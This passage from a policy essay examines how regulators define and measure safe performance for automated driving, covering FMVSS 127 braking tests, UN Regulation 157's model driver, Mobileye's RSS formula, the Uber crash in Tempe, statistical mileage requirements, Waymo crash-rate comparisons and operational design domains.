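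The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, pointed to that variation. In NHTSA's tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time left before collision when the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h a car covers 1.7 metres in that time, which can decide whether it touches the mannequin. The Alliance also noted that only one car in NHTSA's tests of 2023 models had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and that this car had still failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the car had not been designed for the rule and cost less than the average new car. It added that the industry was improving quickly, citing tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target on every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024.

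NHTSA has since become less confident, and in November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests of 2025 models in which the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, NHTSA was concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which they could then not sell. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the change. The Alliance sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule. The court paused the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The case was still pending in November 2026, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder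 aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

The dispute is mostly about how well the cars must perform and by when. The two sides disagree about how many failures to allow, but they agree on what counts as a failure because both can tell whether a car touched the mannequin. FMVSS 127 is therefore good evidence that a regulator can hold a product with learned components to an ordinary performance standard if the function is narrow enough, although the evidence is weaker because the rule is not yet binding.

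Part of even this narrow function is hard to specify. An AEB system must brake before a collision but not when there is no danger, and no one can list every harmless thing it might meet on a road. FMVSS 127 contains two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. Land Line reports that truck drivers, whose vehicles FMVSS 127 does not cover, have told regulators about false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a bend.

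The word "imminent" causes a similar difficulty. The standard requires the system to brake when a collision is imminent, and carmakers asked what that meant. NHTSA removed the word from the track test for vehicles ahead, where only the result determines whether the system passes, but kept it in the general requirement and declined to define it beyond its plain meaning. Between 100 and 145 km/h, the system therefore has to operate, but the rule sets no precise level of performance because no track test establishes one.

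### A model driver in the text of the rule

The UN's lane-keeping regulation, No. 157, covers a broader function. The car must stay in its lane, keep its distance and respond to other vehicles on a motorway without the driver's help. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed the system to change lanes.

The regulation requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Whether a collision is preventable depends on who is trying to prevent it, so the drafters described a driver. An annex gives this model driver a set of fixed abilities, which an engineer can program into a simulation:

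| What the model driver does | Value |
|---|---|
| Perceives a risk from a vehicle in the next lane | when it is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| Evaluates the risk | 0.4 s |
| Begins to brake after that | 0.75 s |
| Reaches full braking | 0.6 s later |
| Brakes at most at | 0.774 times the acceleration due to gravity, or about 7.6 m/s² |

If this driver would have avoided a collision in the simulation, the collision was preventable and the driving system should have avoided it too. Otherwise, the collision is acceptable under the rule. The model turns a vague comparison with human drivers into a calculation that gives the same answer when two laboratories repeat it.

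The main text of the regulation is more direct about one common danger, a slower vehicle that moves into the lane just ahead. Here the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of intrusion satisfies

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

The time to collision (*TTC*) is the gap between the vehicles divided by the relative speed *v*<sub>rel</sub>, which is how much faster the automated car is travelling. The moment of intrusion is when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

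The formula follows from ordinary mechanics. Suppose the automated car takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. During those 0.35 seconds, it closes the gap by 0.35 times the relative speed. While it brakes, it closes the gap by a further *v*<sub>rel</sub>² / (2 × 6) before the two speeds are equal. Dividing the total distance by the relative speed gives the right-hand side of the formula.

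If the automated car is travelling 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster than the other vehicle, the first term is 0.83 seconds and the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other vehicle moves in 13 metres ahead and the automated car hits it, the automated car has failed. If the gap is 10 metres, the requirement does not apply, although the system must still try to reduce the harm.

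The requirement applies only under two further conditions: the other vehicle must keep a constant speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the moment of intrusion. A tester can arrange both on a track, but motorway drivers who have just squeezed into a gap often brake, and the formula does not cover that case.

The model driver may be too lenient a standard. A computer can react faster than a person, so a rule based on human reaction times may excuse collisions that the machine could have prevented. An attentive person also often anticipates. Someone who sees a car closing on a slow lorry in the next lane may ease off before that car moves sideways, whereas the model driver waits for it to drift 0.375 metres. A system could therefore match the model and still drive worse than a good human in heavy traffic. The drafters could improve the model,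 but each addition would require another number that someone would have to justify.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye took a different approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to define a safe distance by considering the worst that the vehicle in front might reasonably do. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives the minimum distance between two cars in the same lane as

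$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car has speed *v*<sub>r</sub> and response time *ρ*, and the front car has speed *v*<sub>f</sub>. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as *b*<sub>max</sub> until it stands still. Meanwhile the rear car accelerates at *a* throughout its response time, and then brakes at no less than *b*<sub>min</sub>. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

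Using the same response time and braking as the UN formula makes the two easier to compare. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and the front car at 10 m/s, *ρ* is 0.35 seconds, both cars brake at 6 m/s², and there is no acceleration during the response. The rear car then travels 7 metres during the response and another 33.3 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 8.3 metres. The minimum distance is 32 metres, compared with 11.8 metres under Regulation 157.

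The two figures differ mostly because the UN formula assumes that the front car continues at 10 m/s, while RSS assumes that it brakes to a standstill. They also serve different purposes. Under RSS, a car that is closer than 32 metres must respond properly, normally by braking until it has restored the distance. If another driver cut in at 15 metres and a crash follows despite this response, that driver is to blame under RSS. The UN figure marks the point beyond which the automated car has no excuse for a collision.

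Besides setting safe distances, RSS prohibits reckless cutting in, requires caution where the view is limited, and states that a driver should give right of way but not take it. It also states that a car should avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another one. RSS defines these recognisable rules of good driving mathematically, so an engineer can check a recorded drive against them automatically.

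The result still depends on numbers that can't be derived mathematically. Raising the response time in the example from 0.35 to 1 second adds 13 metres to the minimum distance. If a regulator chooses very cautious values, automated cars will leave large gaps and other drivers will keep moving into them. If it chooses optimistic values, the proof of safety will rest on assumptions that real vehicles don't meet. For example, the rear car can't brake as hard on a wet road.

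RSS also takes the position and speed of each vehicle as given, so it can establish that a car responded correctly to its sensor data, but not that the data were accurate. The track tests in Regulation 157 also check detection, since a car that fails to detect the other vehicle will hit it. A complete standard for driving needs both a rule for the right response and a test of whether the system recognises the situation that calls for it.

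### The careful and competent driver

Regulation 157 cannot list every situation either. For those it leaves out, it requires the system to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. Other countries' rules use similar wording, and Britain's approval process for automated vehicles uses careful and competent drivers as its benchmark.

The phrase comes from British criminal law, which treats driving as careless if it falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. It works well in court because magistrates use their own knowledge of driving to judge a single event after it has happened, with witnesses and sometimes a recording. Nobody has to state in advance what a careful driver would do about a loose horse on a dual carriageway. A regulator approving a vehicle before anyone uses it has no such event to consider, and so needs either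 a substitute for the magistrates' judgement or a way to predict it.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has tried to build such a substitute for collisions. In 2022, John Scanlon and colleagues at the company reported on simulations of real fatal crashes, reconstructed from records in and around Chandler, Arizona. They replaced one of the drivers with a model of a person who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The model's reaction time depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up, whereas the driver in Regulation 157 has a fixed reaction time. When each replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, the model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%.

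This is a demanding comparison, since few human drivers are attentive all the time. However, Waymo designed the model, chose the crashes and tested its own product, and the sample was small. The exercise also measures only how well a driver avoids an imminent crash. Careful drivers avoid most danger much earlier, by slowing down near a school or staying out of a lorry's blind spot, and a study of reconstructed crashes cannot include the ones they prevented this way.

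Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that simulation tests tend to treat good driving as the absence of collisions, and they want to measure the rest of good driving as well. They give the example of a car that finds an empty place in a busy car park and stops across two spaces. The car would count as safe under most measures because it has hit nothing, but no one would call it competent.

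Their framework is laid out like a spreadsheet. Each row is something a driver must be able to do, such as obeying a bystander who directs traffic after a crash, and each column is one of ten qualities of a good driver, including awareness, patience, anticipation and "roadmanship". Each cell holds measurements of that quality in that task. In the bystander row, the awareness cell might hold how accurately the system perceives the person and how long it takes to detect the event, while the caution cell might hold the stopping distance the car leaves. A threshold turns each measurement into a rating, and the ratings add up to a score for the scenario and then for the whole system.

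The framework at least makes disagreements specific, because engineers can argue about a particular cell instead of the word "competent". But Reddy and colleagues propose it without any measurements, and they acknowledge that their list of tasks is only a baseline. Their thresholds are supposed to come from data on "optimal driving", but someone must first decide which drives were optimal, and that requires the judgement the thresholds were meant to replace. A single score could also let a car make up for poor awareness of pedestrians with excellent parking, unless the regulator sets a minimum for each cell.

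A standard of conduct therefore covers situations that a narrow rule omits, but it has no clear pass condition. It is most useful as an instruction to the people who assess a system and as a reminder that a list of tests is incomplete. It cannot replace the tests, because a maker and a regulator could both apply it honestly and reach opposite verdicts.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. From the car's data it reconstructed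 how the software had interpreted her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
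| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary and partly in the car's path; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow down and sounded a warning |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 71 km/h and was roughly 50 metres from her. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at that speed needs about 28 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on. The software never predicted that she would cross, so it did not brake.

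This was partly because the software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it could no longer use her steady movement across the road to predict where she was going. The software also based its predictions on the classification. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane and treated anything classified as "other" as stationary, and none of these assumptions fitted a person walking a bicycle across the road.

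The NTSB found that the system's design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg did. Uber's engineers certainly knew that people do this, and they intended the car to handle it, but they left it out of the specification. The unstable classifications probably came from the learned part of the system, but people had chosen the rules about goals and tracking, so better training data alone would not have removed the fault.

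Two more design decisions made the outcome worse. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake sharply for no reason. During the delay, the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow down gradually. The system's function did not include reducing the force of an unavoidable impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

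The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the specification had left out, but had done little to make sure she was watching the road.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise one system over the other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 versions that varied how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the results deserve some caution. But they suggest that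 a device with one narrow function, which makers could test against a mannequin, would probably have saved her life when a system meant to do all of the driving did not.

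## Setting a tolerance and showing that it is met

Once regulators have defined a failure, they have to decide how many failures to allow. They can allow none in a fixed set of test runs, as NHTSA does for automatic emergency braking. They can set a rate, such as one failure per million miles. Or they can require the machine to fail less often than the people it replaces. Most public argument about self-driving cars is about this last option.

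How strict a tolerance of zero failures is depends on the number of runs. A car that hits the mannequin on one run in three has about a 6% chance of passing seven runs in a row. Seven clean runs are therefore good evidence that a car doesn't fail that often, but they can't show whether it fails once in 20 runs or once in 20,000. Tolerances set as rates or comparisons are more informative about long-run safety, but showing that they are met takes far more evidence.

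### A failure rate computed over declared conditions

Civil aviation has some of the strictest numerical tolerances. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the scale that aircraft engineers use. A catastrophic failure, one that could destroy the aircraft, may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure and once in 100,000 for a major one.

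Testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day about 270 years, so engineers instead divide the aircraft into systems, work out how serious each failure would be, and combine the probabilities. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but two learned components trained on the same photographs may well fail on the same unusual runway.

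Engineers also trace every requirement for ordinary aircraft software to the lines of code that carry it out, which they can't do for a learned component. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, and with Moss they propose to leave the inside of the component alone and compute how often it fails:

$$P_{fail} = \int p(x)\,F(x)\,dx$$

Here *x* is a combination of operating conditions, and *p*(*x*) describes how often the applicant expects it to occur. *F*(*x*) is 1 if the component fails under those conditions and 0 if it doesn't. The result is the expected share of uses in which the component fails.

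Durand and colleagues study software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Other instruments guide the aircraft too and can catch a mistake, so they class a missed runway as a major failure and allow one per 10,000 approaches. They describe the conditions by the angle of descent (usually close to 3 degrees) and the distance to the runway (up to 4 nautical miles). An algorithm tests the software at one combination of angle and distance, fits a simple model to predict where else it would fail, and uses that model to choose the next combination. This takes far fewer trials than picking combinations at random.

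To illustrate a detector that misses its target, they stopped the algorithm early, after 33 rounds. The resulting detector had a failure probability of 5.8 in 1,000, 58 times the limit. The applicant could then improve the detector or switch it on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit. Under the distribution they assume, the shorter range excludes about 18% of the original conditions. Restricting the range doesn't improve the detector, but it is a legitimate way to pass as long as something reliably keeps the detector off beyond 2 nautical miles.

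The computed probability also depends on two things that the algorithm can't check. The applicant chooses *p*(*x*), so an applicant who underestimates how often pilots approach at odd angles will get a result that is too favorable. The simulated images must also resemble what the camera will see, so Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate the simulator.

### Miles without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, and one failure doesn't affect the chance of another. The probability that it completes *n* miles without failing is then *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. If this probability is only 5%, a clean record over *n* miles would be surprising for a system that fails at rate *r* or more often. A tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

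$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The tester thus needs about three times as many miles as the required average between failures. The formula works for any unit. To show that fewer than one landmine in 1,000 stays live, an army would have to check about 3,000 mines and find none live. To show that the runway detector fails on fewer than one approach in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 approaches. The real images that Durand and colleagues set aside for certification came from nine flights, so nearly all the evidence would have to come from simulation.

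Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, which makes *n* about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and there could be no deaths in that time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before people began to use them.

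The benchmark, the American rate, has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, the requirement falls to 214 million miles, because it is easier to show that a machine beats a worse record.

In 2020 Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver. By June 2026 the company had driven 271.3 million such miles, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, which is within 2% of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Their calculation is therefore out of date as a forecast of what fleets could achieve, although passengers and other road users were exposed to the risk while the miles accumulated. The formula also applies only to a record with no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

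### Why one rate hides the context

The formula assumes a constant rate, but a car fails more often in some conditions than in others. The overall rate *R* is an average of the rates in different contexts, weighted by the share of miles driven in each:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Suppose a car fails once per million miles in ordinary weather and 50 times per million in heavy rain. If 1% of its miles are in heavy rain, the overall rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49 failures per million miles. If the operator expands to a wetter city, where 5% of miles are in heavy rain, the overall rate there is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45. That is more than twice as high, although the car's failure rate in each kind of weather hasn't changed.

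This is an example of distribution shift, which means that situations occur more or less often in use than they did in testing, or that new ones appear. A change in frequency is easier to handle, because an operator that knows the rate in each kind of weather can put the new shares into the formula and predict the result. But if the new city has snow and the car has never driven in snow, the operator has no rate to put in.

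The formula also quantifies London and Danks's objection to a record of two million accident-free miles. Such a record shows with 95% confidence that the overall rate is below 1.5 per million. But if only 1% of the miles were in heavy rain, the car drove just 20,000 miles there, which shows only that the rate in heavy rain is below 150 per million. The example's rate of 50 per million could easily go unnoticed. An operator that kept its cars off the road in rain would have an even better record but no evidence of how they perform in rain.

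London and Danks grant that a car probably encounters several contexts in two million miles, so the record has some value. They propose designing the tests so that the car encounters the situations that matter. Testers who deliberately drive it in heavy rain need only 60,000 failure-free miles there to show that its failure rate in heavy rain is below 50 per million miles. If they relied on ordinary driving, with heavy rain on 1% of miles, they would need six million miles to collect those 60,000.

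### Waymo's crash record

Comparing autonomous vehicles with human drivers avoids having to choose an acceptable number of injuries, because the number can be taken from current traffic. The comparison requires crash counts and mileage for both autonomous vehicles and human drivers in similar places. The United States has no national rule that requires operators to report their mileage, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough data for researchers to use.

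In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published an independent preprint comparing Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It compares these with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas and years. The study leaves out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

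Under a 2021 NHTSA order, operators had to report almost any contact, whereas human drivers often don't report even crashes that cause injury. To make the figures comparable, the three researchers read the operators' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They included doubtful cases, which biases the comparison against the machines. Of 736 genuine crashes across all operators, 159 met this standard, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

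| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Waymo ran into the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
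| Car behind ran into the Waymo | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Pedestrian struck or involved | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist struck or involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with an interval of 60 to 75%. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists don't support a conclusion either way, because one more or one fewer crash would change them greatly.

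The overall result depends on Teoh and colleagues' judgement of which crashes people would report. As a check, they looked at how often the operators had reported police involvement, which was 16% for the rejected crashes, 42% for the doubtful ones and 68% for the accepted ones. They take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes. But the same percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If the percentages also hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the count rises from 64 to about 83 and the reduction shrinks to about 59%, which would still be large.

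The mix of cities matters less. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while human miles were spread more evenly, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

Waymo's own comparison is newer and more than five times as large. It covers the 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and adds Atlanta. The counts in the next table follow from the differences Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human rates as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

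| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

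With this many miles, the reduction for cyclists is now statistically significant, although Waymo counts injuries, whereas Teoh and colleagues counted police-reportable crashes.

Neither comparison shows that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the driverless cars. The human drivers in their study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and have none about a third of the time. Ruling out the human rate would have taken 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

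Waymo says that it has too few miles to show a significant difference in deaths, and it includes them in the category of serious injury or worse. That statement may predate the latest mileage, since an example on the same page still uses 71.1 million miles. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' study, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Zero or one would be hard to attribute to chance, but four would prove little. Waymo would have to publish its number of deaths and a benchmark for its own streets before anyone could claim a significant difference.

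### Disputes about the human benchmark

Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if they use the wrong unit. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles, calculated by dividing all police-reported crashes by all miles driven. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. An operator counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so its rate should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo puts the national figures for 2022 at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore look about 70% worse than them if an analyst used the crash figure as the baseline.

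Researchers also disagree about how dangerous human driving is in the same city. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo gives 6.71. Waymo's figure includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. It also weights the dense streets where Waymo's cars drive most more heavily, while Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's method matches the driving conditions better, but it involves more adjustments, and each could introduce an error. The reduction in injury crashes is less certain for any one city than over all cities, where the two sources report 81% and 82% even though Waymo's rates are about two and a half times as high for both human drivers and its own cars.

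Critics have also pointed out that an empty car has nobody in it to injure. About half of the driverless Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated this effect using crashes from several operators. An injury occurred in 66% of the human-driven crashes in the comparison group and 28% of the driverless crashes. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

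Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole improvement, and the 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes doesn't depend on injuries either. But it doesn't show that a passenger is 82% less likely to be hurt. Working that out would require separate mileage for occupied cars, which nobody publishes.

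Jang found a similar problem with using tows to measure damage. Many crash statistics treat a tow as a sign of serious damage. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes and only the other party's vehicle in 159, although the automated car was usually the one hit. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. A regulator that defined a failure as any crash that requires a tow would be measuring how operators recover their cars as well as how the cars drive.

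Another objection, made in the headline of Streetsblog's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), is that the average driver is a poor standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating human drivers does not by itself make a system safe, because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. They defend the comparison as one of several legitimate questions, and one that researchers can answer quickly from existing records.

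Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average driver shows how they affect traffic as it is now. The company would also like to compare them with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate per mile. It cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Old cars therefore don't explain the difference, but the drivers of recent models include drunk drivers too. By a rough calculation, careful drivers would have to be in injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver to match an 82% reduction. Some may be, but the available data aren't enough to tell.

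Robotaxis can reasonably be compared with taxis and other for-hire vehicles, because they mostly take trips that a professional driver would otherwise have driven. A group called Impact NYC compared Waymo's cars with New York's for-hire vehicles, including taxis, and reported that Waymo's have fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death. The newsletter writer Andrew Miller says this claim is wrong. It is also hard to believe given Waymo's own count of three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one per 90 million miles. For the claim to be true, for-hire drivers in a crowded city would need an even lower rate, unless Impact NYC defines a serious injury differently. Waymo says that no public data allow a comparison with for-hire drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

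Until recently, critics could also object that most of the evidence came from Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the company's record but concedes that some of the analyses had been done only by Waymo's researchers, though outsiders had the data to do them. Teoh and colleagues have since done an independent analysis, but they still had to use Waymo's mileage figures.

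Even a fair comparison with good data is limited as a tolerance, because it counts failures without regard to their kind. A fleet could beat the average and still fail in ways that people find unacceptable. In 2023, for example, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road soon afterwards.

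### What carries over to new conditions and new software

A crash record describes particular software in particular places. When an operator enters a new city, it can start by reweighting that record, as in the example of heavy rain. Waymo already adjusts the human benchmark to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

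Reweighting requires a rate for every context. If an operator has only a little experience in the new city, it can borrow from the old ones. Insurers call one such method credibility weighting, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. In its simplest form, the estimated rate is

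$$\hat{r} = Z\,r_{new} + (1 - Z)\,r_{old}, \qquad Z = \frac{n}{n + k}$$

where *n* is the number of miles in the new city and *k* is how many miles there the old evidence is worth. Suppose the old rate is 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, and the cars have had three such crashes in their first 2 million miles in the new city, a rate of 1.5. If *k* is 6 million, *Z* is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.9. As the miles accumulate, *Z* approaches 1 and the old record ceases to matter.

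The result depends on *k*, which expresses how similar the new city is to the old ones. The differences between earlier cities give some guidance. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its estimates for human drivers range more widely, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This relative consistency is a reason to expect a similar Waymo rate in another warm American city, but not in Minneapolis, because none of Waymo's five areas has appreciable snow. For Minneapolis, *k* should be close to zero until the cars have driven through a winter there.

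Miles driven with older software may similarly not show how new software performs. Waymo combines all its versions into one record, arguing that splitting it would leave too few crashes to analyse and that researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' safety systems together. It adds that recent miles make up much of the total, and the fleet did drive more than 90 million of its 271.3 million miles in the first half of 2026. But the combined record covers Waymo's service over several years, and a regulator may want to know about the version released last week.

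Waymo's fleet drives about 3.5 million miles a week, so a new software version installed on every car would cover roughly 10 million miles in three weeks. Human drivers would have about 17 airbag crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars have averaged about three. Three weeks would therefore be enough to show that the new version still had fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, but not that it was as good as the last version. A version twice as dangerous would average six airbag crashes, but one as good as the last would also have six or more about 8% of the time. To show that its rate of fatal crashes was below the human rate, the new version would need about nine months without a fatal crash, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

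Tests that engineers can repeat are more useful for comparing versions. Durand and colleagues would keep a set of real images that developers never see and run every new detector on it. A detector that passed last month and fails today has become worse on those images, whatever the crash statistics later show. The set loses its value if developers see the images, because they can then train the detector on the ones it got wrong. Durand and colleagues would therefore tell developers only what the failures had in common, such as a low sun or a steep approach.

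## Defining the operating conditions and staying within them

A maker can respond to London and Danks by declaring the contexts for which it designed its driving system. Engineers call these contexts the operational design domain, or domain. Declaring a domain is the main attempt to restore the context that a performance standard needs. If a maker declares a domain of dry city streets, testers know where to test, and a regulator can limit its approval to those streets. Someone or something then has to keep the car within its domain, and a driverless car has to do most of this itself.

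### Writing a domain down

The engineering association SAE International defines a driving system's operational design domain as the conditions for which its maker specifically designed it. These can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and kinds of road or traffic that must be present or absent. PAS 1883 (British Standards Institution, 2020) and ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) list attributes for which each maker sets its own limits. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, points out that these lists describe the surroundings of vehicles in general, whereas a domain belongs to one system and changes with its sensors and design.

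Shakeri writes a domain as a set of statements, each comparing one attribute with a value, and all of them must be true at once. A hypothetical robotaxi in one city might have these:

| Attribute | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Place | Inside a mapped boundary around the city |
| Road type | City streets, no motorways |
| Speed of the car | At most 60 km/h |
| Rain | Less than 0.77 cm per hour |
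| Visibility in fog | At least 244 m |
| Snow | None |
| Light | Day or night |

The rain and fog limits come from a scale in Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, in which heavy rain starts at 0.77 cm per hour. A car driving at 45 km/h in 0.3 cm of rain per hour, with visibility of 900 metres, is inside the domain. If the rain increases to 0.9 cm per hour, the car is outside the domain, even though it still meets every other condition.

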